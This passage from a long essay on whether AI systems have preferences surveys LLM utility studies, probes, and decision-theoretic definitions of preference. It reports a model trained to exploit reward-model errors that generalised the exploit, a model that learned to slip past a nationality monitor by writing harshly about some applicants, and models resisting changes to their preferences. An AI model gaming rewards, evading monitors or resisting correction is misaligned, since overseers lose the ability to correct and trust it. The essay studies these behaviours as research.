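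P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )
```

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If a kayak has a mean of 1, a parrot has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. The researchers searched for the means and variances that best matched the recorded answers and checked them against answers they had held back.

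This worked better for larger language models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the stamp collector's. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

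Some of the fitted utilities were alarming. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, Mazeika and colleagues estimated how utility grows with the number of lives saved in each country, using a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b. If the curve is ln(N) for one country and ln(N) + 2.3 for another, saving one person in the second country has the same utility as saving ten in the first, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to accept futures in which their preferences had reversed. This is similar to the boy's reluctance to press a button that would remove his wish to be an astronaut, although Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show present models actively resisting changes.

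The researchers conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, but consistency alone is weak support for this. A restaurant guide ranks restaurants consistently and has no desires. A network trained on a lot of text about kayaks, poverty and asteroids could rank events by how people tend to talk about them, and the researchers themselves suspect that shared training text explains why the rankings of larger models resemble one another. A format that allows only "A" or "B" also forces the model to choose, whether or not it has a preference. The fit also assumes that a model tends to choose what it prefers, so even perfect data would not solve the sign-flip problem.

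### Adding a neutral answer

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the ranking depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the phrasing, relabelled the options, and put long software logs before the question. For both GPT-4o and a smaller related model, the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. In every version, the model still had to choose between two options.

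In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pairing of 11 countries, using two rating scales. They averaged the ratings instead of fitting curves as Mazeika did, but the model still favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint in 100% of the comparisons, and every country received the same score.

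They conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to the way the researchers ask. A defender of the fitted utilities could answer that training has taught GPT-4o to profess equality, and that the forced choices reveal its underlying preferences. People can profess equality and act otherwise, but the forced choices are also only answers, with no lives at stake. By Thornley and colleagues' behavioural definition, GPT-4o does prefer some lives to others when it has two options, because it chooses them reliably. The definition doesn't settle what to say when the model is offered a third option and always takes it. Each experiment describes part of GPT-4o's strategy, and neither shows that it values one Japanese life at ten American ones.

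Khan and colleagues found that trivial changes mattered in other tests too. They put 180 opinion-survey questions to five models and varied whether "very important" came first or last among the answers, and whether the model had to reply in words or with a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the human answers of different countries. In a hiring exercise, the models rated pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating moved the average by 0.77 on the normalised scale when the letters differed in long-term or short-term orientation, but by only 0.015 when they differed in attitude to hierarchy. Because the effect varied this much, one stable result is little evidence that others will be stable.

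Language models are not perfectly consistent, even when the wording is fixed. Mazeika's method treats the inconsistency as noise around one true ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that assumption with a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks apples over pears 80% of the time and pears over plums 70% of the time, it should pick apples over plums at least 80% of the time. A single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item always satisfies this condition. Every model violated it on every dataset, by more than such a ranking could explain. The violations remained when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same.

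A mixture of rankings can easily produce such violations. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings at random each time it answers: apple, pear, plum; pear, plum, apple; or plum, apple, pear. Two-thirds of the time, it will choose apples over pears, pears over plums, and plums over apples when offered each pair. Each ranking is consistent, but the combined choices form a cycle. Some violations are still compatible with Mazeika's formula, because it gives each event its own variance, and unequal variances can break the condition without changing the order of the means. But if several rankings describe the model better than one, there may be no answer to which ranking is the model's own.

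### What models say, choose and work for

Asking a model "which would you prefer?" elicits a stated preference, and Mazeika and colleagues classify their own method as mainly of this kind. Other researchers compare a model's general statements with its choices in concrete situations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) starts from a base question and adds a context or changes the framing, for example by rewording an option that first read "100 individuals are saved". If the model's choice changes, the principle it seemed to hold in general does not govern that case.

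*Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the gap between a model's stated rankings and its choices in concrete scenarios depends on which questions the researcher lets it answer neutrally. When models could answer the general questions neutrally but had to choose in the scenarios, their rankings matched their choices much better, because weak and undecided comparisons dropped out. When models could answer neutrally in the scenarios, many kept replying "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

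A choice in a described scenario still has no consequences for the model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested twenty models from ten providers by having them carry out the tasks they chose. When choosing between a short and a long version of the same task, the models took the short version more often if the task was tedious than if it was creative. They tended to prefer explaining concepts and troubleshooting, well-written questions, and questions from people who seemed distressed. They almost always preferred questions that the researchers call "leisure-eliciting" to every category of question written by humans. The paper defines "revealed preference" as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and by that definition these models have preferences that are partly shared across companies. The definition leaves open whether a model is any worse off when it gets the tedious task.

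If a model prefers an outcome in the way a person does, it should try harder to bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first used Mazeika's method to fit utilities for outcomes such as saving people of a given nationality or religion, saving animals, or enacting a policy. The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94%. Then they asked each model to write a competition entry, which was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident, or a translation from Chinese. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of language models judged the two entries without seeing the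 promises.

Over 8,400 such pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time once ties were left out, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The same set-up did detect other influences on quality:

| What the researchers compared | How often the named entry won |
| --- | --- |
| A highly ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
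| An exhortation to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer against "a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The exhortation raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were not already doing their best. Larger differences in utility did not improve the essays, and letting the models reason before writing made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices do not identify desires that motivate a model the way similar preferences would motivate an animal.

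An obvious objection is that effort depends on belief as well as desire. A model might care about the lives but not believe the sponsor exists. People don't work harder either when a stranger makes them a promise like that. The models wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, which is some evidence against the objection because they seem to have taken those promises seriously. But training against harmful requests could produce that effect even if the models don't believe in the sponsor. The result could also reflect a different preference. A model that wanted above all to do what its user asks would respond to exhortations and ignore the sponsor, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

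Models' measured preferences predict some of their behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues, earlier in 2026, found that models gave donation advice and refused requests in line with these preferences, with mixed or null effects on how well they performed tasks. The fitted utilities seem to carry over to other choices and advice but not to effort, whereas in people choices and effort go together often enough that we use the word "want" for both.

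### Looking for goals inside the network

We learned more about the fruit programs by editing the pear's number than we could have by watching them for any length of time. Researchers have tried similar experiments with trained networks, where the hard part is finding the number.

When a language model reads "You receive a kayak", each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, to produce utilities that match the model's choices. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. Each probe was applied to one event at a time, so the network contains something like a score for the kayak even without an alternative to compare it with. But a probe shows only that the information is present. The network might represent how pleasant an event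 would be for an ordinary person because this helps it write about the event, and the probe would detect that whether or not it affected the model's choices.

Changing a network's internal numbers tests whether they affect its behaviour. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. They found eleven channels, grids of intermediate numbers, that track where the cheese is. By altering these channels, they could partly redirect the mouse to other places. The network also pursued more than one goal, depending on the context, so the cheese channels explain only part of its behaviour. Still, these channels are much closer to the pear's number than a probe's output is. The study also answers Rajcic and Søgaard's failure to read goals from weights, at least for one small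 network, because the cheese's location can be found in what the network computes as it runs.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a language model's utilities by training it further. They used another model to simulate an assembly of citizens, then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, to match the assembly's votes. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training adjusts the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", which are behaviour, though the researchers describe it as reshaping the preferences beneath the behaviour. One piece of evidence suggests that more than a habit of answering changed. On open questions, the retrained model named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before, so most of the link between its forced choices and its free answers remained.

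A different kind of test starts with a goal that researchers train into the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which developers use to score answers, even where those scores are wrong. They first trained it on invented documents about the reward models' errors, such as a bias toward recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the errors, leaving the rest out of this training. The model also exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This matters for whether the model wants something, because separate habits would not extend to new cases. One fact about the reward models changed its answers in many places, much as one stored number determines many rows of the fruit table.

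Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was, and three of them found it. They questioned the model, searched its training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's intermediate numbers down into more interpretable components. The team that failed could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. This is encouraging for studying models' internals, but the successful teams also had the documents from which the model had learned its objective, and no such documents would exist for a goal that emerged from ordinary training.

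### The agent, the character and the network

If anything here has desires, it may be a larger program built around the language model rather than the model itself. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that such programs, called language agents, have desires. A language agent has files that store its observations, plans and aims in ordinary sentences. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where one agent's initial description included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. The surrounding program fed this aim and the agent's important memories into the language model, which wrote a plan for each day. The agent invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and worked their suggestions into the party.

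The party planner seems to satisfy the action-based theory of desire in the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, which the paper quotes. An interpretationist should agree, because little besides the party connects all those conversations. The planner also meets the demand for an inner cause better than the constant program does. Its aim is a sentence in a file, and a programmer who replaced the party with a chess tournament would expect different invitations. The main opposing theory is hedonic. It defines desire as a disposition to take pleasure in something, so an agent that cannot feel pleasure wants nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a being could act purely out of duty, without pleasure, and still have desires.

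That seems to be a good reason to say the whole agent wants a party, but it gives no reason to think the language model inside it does. The same model, GPT-3.5, also ran the other residents, so if it wanted everything they wanted, it would want many incompatible things.

On one view, every chatbot is a character, like the residents of Smallville. A network trained on human writing learns to continue the words of many kinds of speaker. Further training makes it continue, by default, as a helpful assistant, and some developers write a description of that assistant's character. On this view, the assistant's wants would belong to the network roughly as Hamlet's wants belong to the actor who plays him.

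One of Mazeika's side experiments supports this view. The researchers told a single network, a larger version of Llama, that it was one American politician and then another, and fitted utilities to its answers each time. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump only 0.13, although the weights were identical. A fitted utility function is therefore a property of a network together with a prompt, and when the prompt names nobody, the function describes whoever answers by default. Khan and colleagues also got different ratings of the same letters when they addressed the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the "world-class" writers wrote better than the "skilled" ones.

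The comparison with actors is also weaker because an actor has wants of his own apart from the role. Nobody has shown that a language model has anything comparable behind the assistant, though the view doesn't require it. Calling the wants fictional doesn't make them harmless, because an assistant that can send messages and run programs has real effects whoever is thought to have the wants. The default character may be what's worth studying to predict what a model will do, and researchers can study it because its answers stay steady across languages and wordings.

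Sceptics say that language models have no wants at this level either, and only produce text that resembles the speech of people who do. They can cite the neutral answers, the circular choices and the promises that failed to motivate. These results are strong evidence against the claim that a language model ranks outcomes in a single order and acts on that ranking wherever it can. They are much weaker evidence against narrower claims, such as that a model is disposed to choose some tasks over others. A sceptic who also denies the narrower claims has to say what more a preference requires, and theories of desire disagree about that.

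### Lies, reflexes and changed minds

It is hard to tell whether the models believed in the sponsor, and researchers who want to catch language models lying face the same difficulty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, look for reliable examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Researchers need such examples to check whether a detector works, but to label one they have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues argue that this is difficult at best, and that for current language models there may be no determinate answer.

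Suppose a model says in one conversation that a bridge is safe, and in another, after a long and unusual prompt, that it is about to collapse. If its belief stayed the same, one of the statements was a lie, and we should look for a motive. If the prompt changed its belief, it was honest both times. Smith and colleagues report that prompts sometimes appear to change what a model believes. An observer can therefore explain the same transcript by assuming a change in either the model's goal or its belief. Alice's poker hand had the same ambiguity, but there the belief and the desire were on separate lines of code. Nobody knows where to find the equivalent of those lines in a language model, or whether it exists. Researchers often get their examples by asking a model to play a deceiver, which also makes it unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is just following instructions.

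Behaviour that looks deliberate can also be a learned habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. They also describe a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned the concealment, or it may only have acquired a tendency to write harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the tendency is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could establish it.

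To tell a reflex from a motive, an experimenter can change what the behaviour would achieve. If a dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned a routine. With a language model, the experimenter can change the prompt so that a lie would no longer fool anyone, or would no longer help, and see whether the model still tells it. This is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents, and a prompt is much easier to change than a maze. But the test works only if the new prompt gives the model the intended beliefs. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may have no such motive, or it may not have believed the prompt.

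## Can a preference be defined without reference to the outside world?

Researchers test a language model's motives by changing its prompt, because text is all that reaches the model. But the motives they are looking for concern things outside the text, such as bridges, borrowers and money. The same problem arises for every program, because its computation consists only of receiving inputs, changing the contents of its memory and producing outputs. If a program's preference is about stamps or people, we have to either explain how it comes to be about them or define the preference without referring to them.

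### The stamp collector

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, tells a story about a robot that collects trinkets. It always picks the option it expects will leave it with the most stamps, and it ignores dice, bottle caps and sticks unless it predicts that it can soon trade them for stamps. Some naive philosophers name it the stamp collector, then discover that it runs on a program that learns about the world only through sensors in the robot's eyes and inventory. One of them concludes that the robot can't be after real stamps, since it has no access to them, and must be trying to raise the stamp counter in its memory.

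Soares finds two mistakes in this. First, the philosophers imagine a little person inside the robot who can reach the memory but not the inventory, when the program has no more direct access to the hardware that stores the counter than to the stamps. Second, they explain one choice with another when they say that the robot chooses outcomes with more stamps by choosing outcomes with a higher counter. A real explanation would describe steps that aren't choices. The program builds a model of the world from sensor data, predicts how many stamps the inventory will contain after each action, and outputs the action with the highest predicted number.

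Somebody could also build a robot that tries to raise its counter. Its program would also have to predict how each outcome would affect a particular place in its own memory. The two robots would behave differently, so an experiment can tell them apart. In the story, an experimenter offers the stamp-collecting robot a choice between one stamp and an increase of ten in its counter. The robot takes the stamp. It still takes the stamp when the experimenter offers an unimaginably large increase instead, or the highest value the counter can hold.

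The philosophers then decide that refusing the offer must give the robot a quantity they call "stampyness", and later that it must get "micro-stampyness" at the moment of choosing. By then their explanation has become the greedy pair, in which a program gets 1 for doing whatever it does. Soares tells the same story about people. When a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child, the philosophers say that the pleasure of jumping must have outweighed everything else.

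The dialogue shows that it doesn't follow from a program handling only internal states that it wants only internal states. Some programs may still want internal states, and the experiment can fail to detect them. A robot that wants to raise its counter would also take the stamp if its model didn't include experimenters who can write to its memory, because it would see no other way to raise the counter.

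Soares's explanation relies on the robot's model being correlated with the world. This is easy to accept while the model is roughly right, but it's harder to say what the robot wants if it learns that the world contains nothing quite like the things in its model.

### When the world turns out to be different

Suppose programmers teach an agent classical physics and give it the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined in its new ontology, and may not appear there at all, so it can no longer use the goal to judge which states are better. This is an example of an ontological crisis from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent in such a crisis has to reinterpret its goal before it can make any plans.

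People have such crises too. A participant in one LessWrong discussion gave the example of personal identity. Many of our plans concern "me in the future", which works as long as exactly one future person fits that description. If a teleporter built a copy of the traveller at the destination and destroyed the original after a delay, two people would fit it for a while. A traveller may agree to this beforehand, but the original will probably start to complain while waiting to be destroyed.

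An agent can avoid the problem if its goal concerns only its own inputs. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on its reward channel. The set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever physicists discover, so AIXI's goal never needs reinterpreting. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may try to manipulate. So we can define a preference without mentioning the outside world, but AIXI's preference is the wrong one for most purposes. The naive philosophers thought the stamp collector had a similar preference.

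De Blanc instead translates the goal. He works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the old state, and the agent senses something that depends on the new state. Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The translation φ gives each state s of the new model a probability of matching each state t of the old one, and the new state inherits the average utility of its matches:

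```
U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)
```

The translation should depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should be nearly a one-to-one match. To find such a φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. He looks for the two maps that minimise

```
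Σ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ]  +  D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ)  +  D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)
```

Here Tˣ is the table of probabilities for moving between states when the agent takes action x, A is the table of what the agent senses in each state, and the sum covers all actions. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The terms in the brackets are small if each model can simulate the other. That is, if we translate a state into the other model, apply the action there and translate back, we get about the same prediction as when we apply the action in the original model. The last two terms are small if both models predict the same sensations.

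In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. Most people would say it should still stand at the right end. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best translation agreed. The table also shows what this translation does to a different goal, in which each step to the right was worth 1 more:

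| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old one | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right adds 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The simulation works less well in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent is on the middle square, translates its position into the old model, moves right in that model and translates the result back. By the published numbers, it would assign a probability of about 0.50 to being at the right end and only about 0.36 to being on the fourth square, where it would really be. This does not harm the original goal, because the right ends of the two models match exactly.

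De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he leaves open what to do if somebody replaces the agent's sensors or motors. That gap matters because the method matches states by what the agent can do and sense in them, so it relies on the inputs and outputs staying the same while everything else about the world changes. A year earlier, Nesov had proposed defining preference using the inputs and outputs alone.

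### Ranking strategies instead of outcomes

A reader commenting on *The problem of pseudofriendliness* asked whether a theist with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. How he could do so is hard to see if his preference is about souls. The reader doubted that anyone could have a fixed preference without a fixed ontology.

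Nesov replied that a preference is what someone would want on reflection, with unlimited computing power, not what they now believe they want. This is why he compared it to the meaning of a program, which the source code fixes even if nobody can compute it. He thought we could define a preference by specifying a process that determines it, without carrying the process out. On this view, the theist who stops believing in souls can keep the same preference while learning more about what it implies.

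Nesov's definition of preference leaves out the outside world. He assumes that the agent is software on an ordinary computer, with definite inputs and outputs, and defines its preference as an ordering of its possible strategies, which he calls a syntactic preference. He calls ignoring everything beyond the inputs and outputs "ontological boxing". If physicists replace atoms with something else in their theories, the program still has the same possible strategies, so the ordering needs no translation.

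A preference defined without reference to the outside world can later be interpreted in terms of it. Logicians distinguish a formal system, a set of symbols with rules, from a model, a structure that the symbols describe. Rapaport, a philosopher of computer science, sees the same relation between a program and the process that runs it, with the program as syntax and the process as semantics. Nesov suggests placing the agent program inside all possible "world programs" and restating its ranking of strategies as a ranking of the outcomes they produce there. This doesn't require deciding whether any of these world programs is the real world.

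The smallest interesting case is an agent that receives one bit and returns one bit. It has four possible strategies: copy the input, always return 1, always return 0, and reverse the input. Suppose it prefers them in that order. That ordering is a complete syntactic preference, though it says nothing about what the bits stand for. A world program that explains the order is

```
def world():
    return 2 * (agent(1) == 1) + (agent(0) == 0)
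```

where a comparison counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

| Strategy | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 | Result of world() |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the input | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse the input | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This could describe a greenhouse where input 1 means rain and output 1 closes the roof. Closing the roof in the rain is worth 2, and opening it in dry weather is worth 1. Or input 1 could mean that a visitor is ringing the doorbell, and output 1 could open the front door. Both interpretations fit the order, and nothing in the order makes it a preference about rain.

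Because Nesov ranks whole strategies, he allows preferences that we can't build up one answer at a time. There are 24 ways to rank four strategies without ties, but only 8 of them can come from scoring the answer to each input separately and adding the scores. Together, the copying and reversing strategies use the same four input-output pairs as the two constant strategies. Separate scores therefore give both pairs of strategies the same total, so the two constant strategies can't both rank above the other two. An agent that ranks both constant strategies highest cares about giving the same answer whatever it hears. To explain that preference, we need a world program that compares the agent's answers, such as one where two copies of the agent in separate rooms win a prize only if they agree.

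Nobody could write out such an ordering for a realistic program. Even a program with ten input bits and one output bit has 2¹⁰²⁴ strategies, a number with more than 300 digits, so the ordering has to come from some shorter definition.

### You and the paperclip maximiser

Nesov also needed to define when two agents have the same preference without mentioning anything they might both want. He said they do if they agree on what should be done and thought in each epistemic state. An epistemic state is normally a state of knowledge, but Nesov includes everything that makes up the mind.

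The reader tried this on a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible. If he were in the same state of mind as the maximiser, he would want paperclips, and if the maximiser were in his, it would want what he wants. So every agent seems to have the same preference. Nesov answered that the reader and the maximiser disagree about what the maximiser should do when it is in a given state.

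In the test, therefore, each agent judges what the other should do, without imagining being the other. Suppose the paperclipper is a one-bit program that runs a factory. Input 1 means somebody has an arm in the machinery, and output 1 stops the line. The paperclipper ranks "always 0" first, while any decent person would rank "copy the input" first for the same program. They agree about input 0 but disagree about input 1, so their preferences differ. We needed the story about the arm to work out the rankings, but we can compare them without it.

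It is less clear how a boxed agent makes such judgments. Nesov said that it has preferences only about its own thoughts and actions, and that other agents exist for it only as concepts in its mind. In the factory example both rankings cover the same four strategies, but a person and a paperclipper normally have very different inputs and outputs. Someone would have to work out what the person's preference implies for a different program, and Nesov admitted that a technical statement of the test still needed work. The reader also worried that people with crude ontologies would be judging people with better ones. Nesov replied that programs don't differ in ontology, because each works only with its own computations. He expected whether two agents share a preference to be uncomputable in general, although we can answer the question in special cases, such as two copies of one program.

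The proposal also needs a sharp boundary around the mind. People do some of their thinking outside their heads, and irrelevant low-level events affect what happens inside a brain. Nesov therefore said that a brain wouldn't work but an emulated spaceship would. The ship's preference would concern what should be done on board in each of its states.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the word "dualistic" for agents that exist outside their environment and interact with it only in set ways. AIXI, the standard example, is uncomputable but deals with computable environments, so it can't be part of any of them. Theories of dualistic agents also tend not to cover agents that reason about themselves. A real program runs on a chip inside the world it affects, and the chip can overheat or lose power. Boxing deliberately separates the agent from the world to define its preference. That seems acceptable as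 a definition, provided the world programs can put the agent back inside the world afterwards.

### A preference as a fixed program

Nesov's second formulation defines a preference without reference to the outside world. It grew out of Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either both of two boxes or only the second. The first box always contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

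*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) models the puzzle with two programs that take no input, agent() and world(). The agent() program returns 1 to take only the second box or 2 to take both, and world() calls agent() and returns the winnings. The agent can read the source code of both programs. It searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements such as "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 1,000", and returns the action with the highest proven winnings. It easily proves that 1 leads to 1,000,000 and 2 leads to 1,000, so it returns 1.

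In a comment on the post, Nesov proposed a version in which the calls have different names:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent1() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent2() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor uses agent1(), while agent2() picks the boxes. The agent knows its own code only as agent3(), which needn't look anything like the other two. If it can prove that agent1() and agent2() both return whatever agent3() returns, it can derive the same two statements as before, and it takes one box. If it recognises only agent2() as itself, it will treat the prediction as settled, reason that taking both boxes always adds $1,000, and leave with $1,000. Nesov (2010) makes the same point with a slightly different version in *Controlling Constant Programs*, and argues that the agent should work out the dependence on its action for itself, rather than have it built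 into the problem.

This world program has no parameters and never mentions agent3(). It defines a number. Nesov called this fixed program, which computes utility, a prototype of the notion of preference. The greenhouse program becomes the same kind of definition once we replace each call to agent() with the agent's own code. After that, the program's text doesn't show which parts belong to the greenhouse and which to the agent.

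Deciding still has a point even though the code already fixes the output of world(). The agent doesn't know that output, but it can choose which statements about its own decision are true. When it makes "agent() returns 1" true, it also settles what world() returns.

This works only because the agent can't prove too early what it will do. Anything follows from a false assumption, so if the agent could prove that it won't take both boxes, it could also prove that taking both would win a billion dollars. It would then take both, contradicting its own proof. Slepnev argues that this can't happen as long as the agent's proof system is consistent.

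### Would a function do as well?

One reader suggested that a function captures preference better than a program does, because many programs compute the same function. The choice normally wouldn't matter, but it might here because the agent tries to prove theorems about the source code. With finite resources, it may prove something about one program that it can't prove about another that computes the same function.

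Nesov insisted on a program. The world program takes no parameters, so it computes a single constant. He added that it matters how the program defines the constant, and "not at all what that constant is". The reason is clear if we compare the Newcomb program with a program that consists of the line "return 1000000". For an agent that takes one box, both return the same number, so by Scott and Strachey's standard they have the same meaning, like the two fruit programs. But the agent can learn which action is better only from the Newcomb program.

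This is compatible with Nesov's comparison of preference with meaning. The comparison suggested that the wording of a program doesn't matter, but it concerns the step from an agent's source code to its preference. Once we have the preference, we still have to express it, and the agent then needs a definition it can reason from.

Nesov went on to allow a definition to be any logical theory, meaning a set of axioms from which other statements follow, and not just a program. The reader welcomed this because it made the choice of programs look less arbitrary, but pointed out that there were still many deductive systems to choose from. Nesov said he wouldn't settle that choice. Nesov's *Ambient Decision Theory* describes the resulting approach as a variant of updateless decision theory. Wei Dai's original theory left the agent's mathematical reasoning to an unspecified "mathematical intuition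 module", while Nesov's variant uses first-order logic.

In the logical version, the agent's definition fixes a constant A, the actual action, and the preference fixes a constant U, the actual utility. The agent then looks for a function F that connects them. It must be able to prove that F(A) = U and that, for each action X it might take, F(X) equals some definite utility. Without the second requirement, the agent could define F(X) as "the actual utility, whatever that is" for every X, which would be correct but wouldn't help it choose. Nesov showed that any two functions that meet both requirements agree about every possible action, unless the agent can prove a contradiction.

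This partly answers the worry about different programs. If the agent can prove the same F from two world programs, it will make the same choice with either, however differently they are written. But real agents have limited time, and if one program is so convoluted that the proofs take too long, the agent may choose badly with it and well with the other. So the agent can act differently under two definitions even when the same action is best under both.

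### Reality, errors and extraction

A critic of syntactic preference objected that his preferences seem to depend on what reality ultimately is. He suspected that reality consists of all possible mathematical structures, and he said he wouldn't know what he preferred until he had worked out what that meant. What would happen if somebody extracted his preference before then?

Nesov replied that designers should be lazy, and leave to a Friendly AI any problem they don't have to solve to build it. The critic may not know what reality is, but he has some way of investigating it, and that process of discovery already defines his preference. An AI with the same syntactic preference would pursue the question in the same sense as the critic would, even if its designers never understood what the question was about.

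This reply is partly right. An ordering of strategies ranks whole plans for reading, experimenting and changing one's mind, so it can include an interest in the nature of reality. But it can't reflect a difference that no input could ever reveal. Suppose somebody secretly replaces all the stamps around the stamp collector with forgeries that no test could detect. A human collector would feel cheated if he knew, because he wanted real stamps. The robot has the same possible strategies as before, and no reason to rank them differently. If wanting real stamps is different from wanting perfect forgeries, a syntactic preference doesn't contain everything the collector wants. Nesov can answer that the missing part would never change what anybody should do, which may be enough for someone building a machine to act on the collector's behalf.

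The same critic asked how Nesov would separate true preferences from the effects of limited computing power and faulty hardware or software. If we could translate people's preferences directly into preferences about mathematical structures, we might bypass the errors without identifying them. Nesov's answer, which he said he had reached only a few days earlier, was that people care about what happens in the world, and the world includes the hardware that an agent runs on. An agent that correctly implements human preference would therefore look after its hardware for the same reason it looks after anything else useful. The formal definition wouldn't need to specify which object was the agent's own hardware.

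That explains how an agent would deal with faults once it had the right preference, but not how to keep the faults out of the preference. If a tired person signs a bad contract, someone has to decide whether the signature shows what she wants or shows a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that her behaviour alone can't settle this. An ordering of strategies can't settle it either, because we would need to separate the mistakes from the wants before we could write the ordering down.

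Wei Dai asked how we would be better off with such an AI than we are today. The AI would apparently contain exact simulations of us, which would have to build another AI to work out their own preferences, and so on forever. Nesov answered that the AI would look for the best strategy according to people's preference, rather than do what people do. It would be better than people at finding that strategy, and it would keep the preference from drifting while it worked.

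Another participant, who had been puzzled in the same way, concluded that Nesov had explained what kind of object a preference is but not how to derive an agent's preference from its program. Nesov agreed, and said his ideas about how to do this were still too vague to share usefully.

Nesov favored extraction over writing down our preferences about the world by hand. He thought that people couldn't write them down, and that even if they could, changes in ontology would make the result nearly useless. His critic proposed two other ways to solve the ontology problem. People seem to be able to carry their preferences over from one ontology to another when they have to, so researchers could find out how they do it and program that into the AI. Or researchers could identify the true ontology, perhaps the set of all mathematical structures, and translate human preferences into it once and for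 all.

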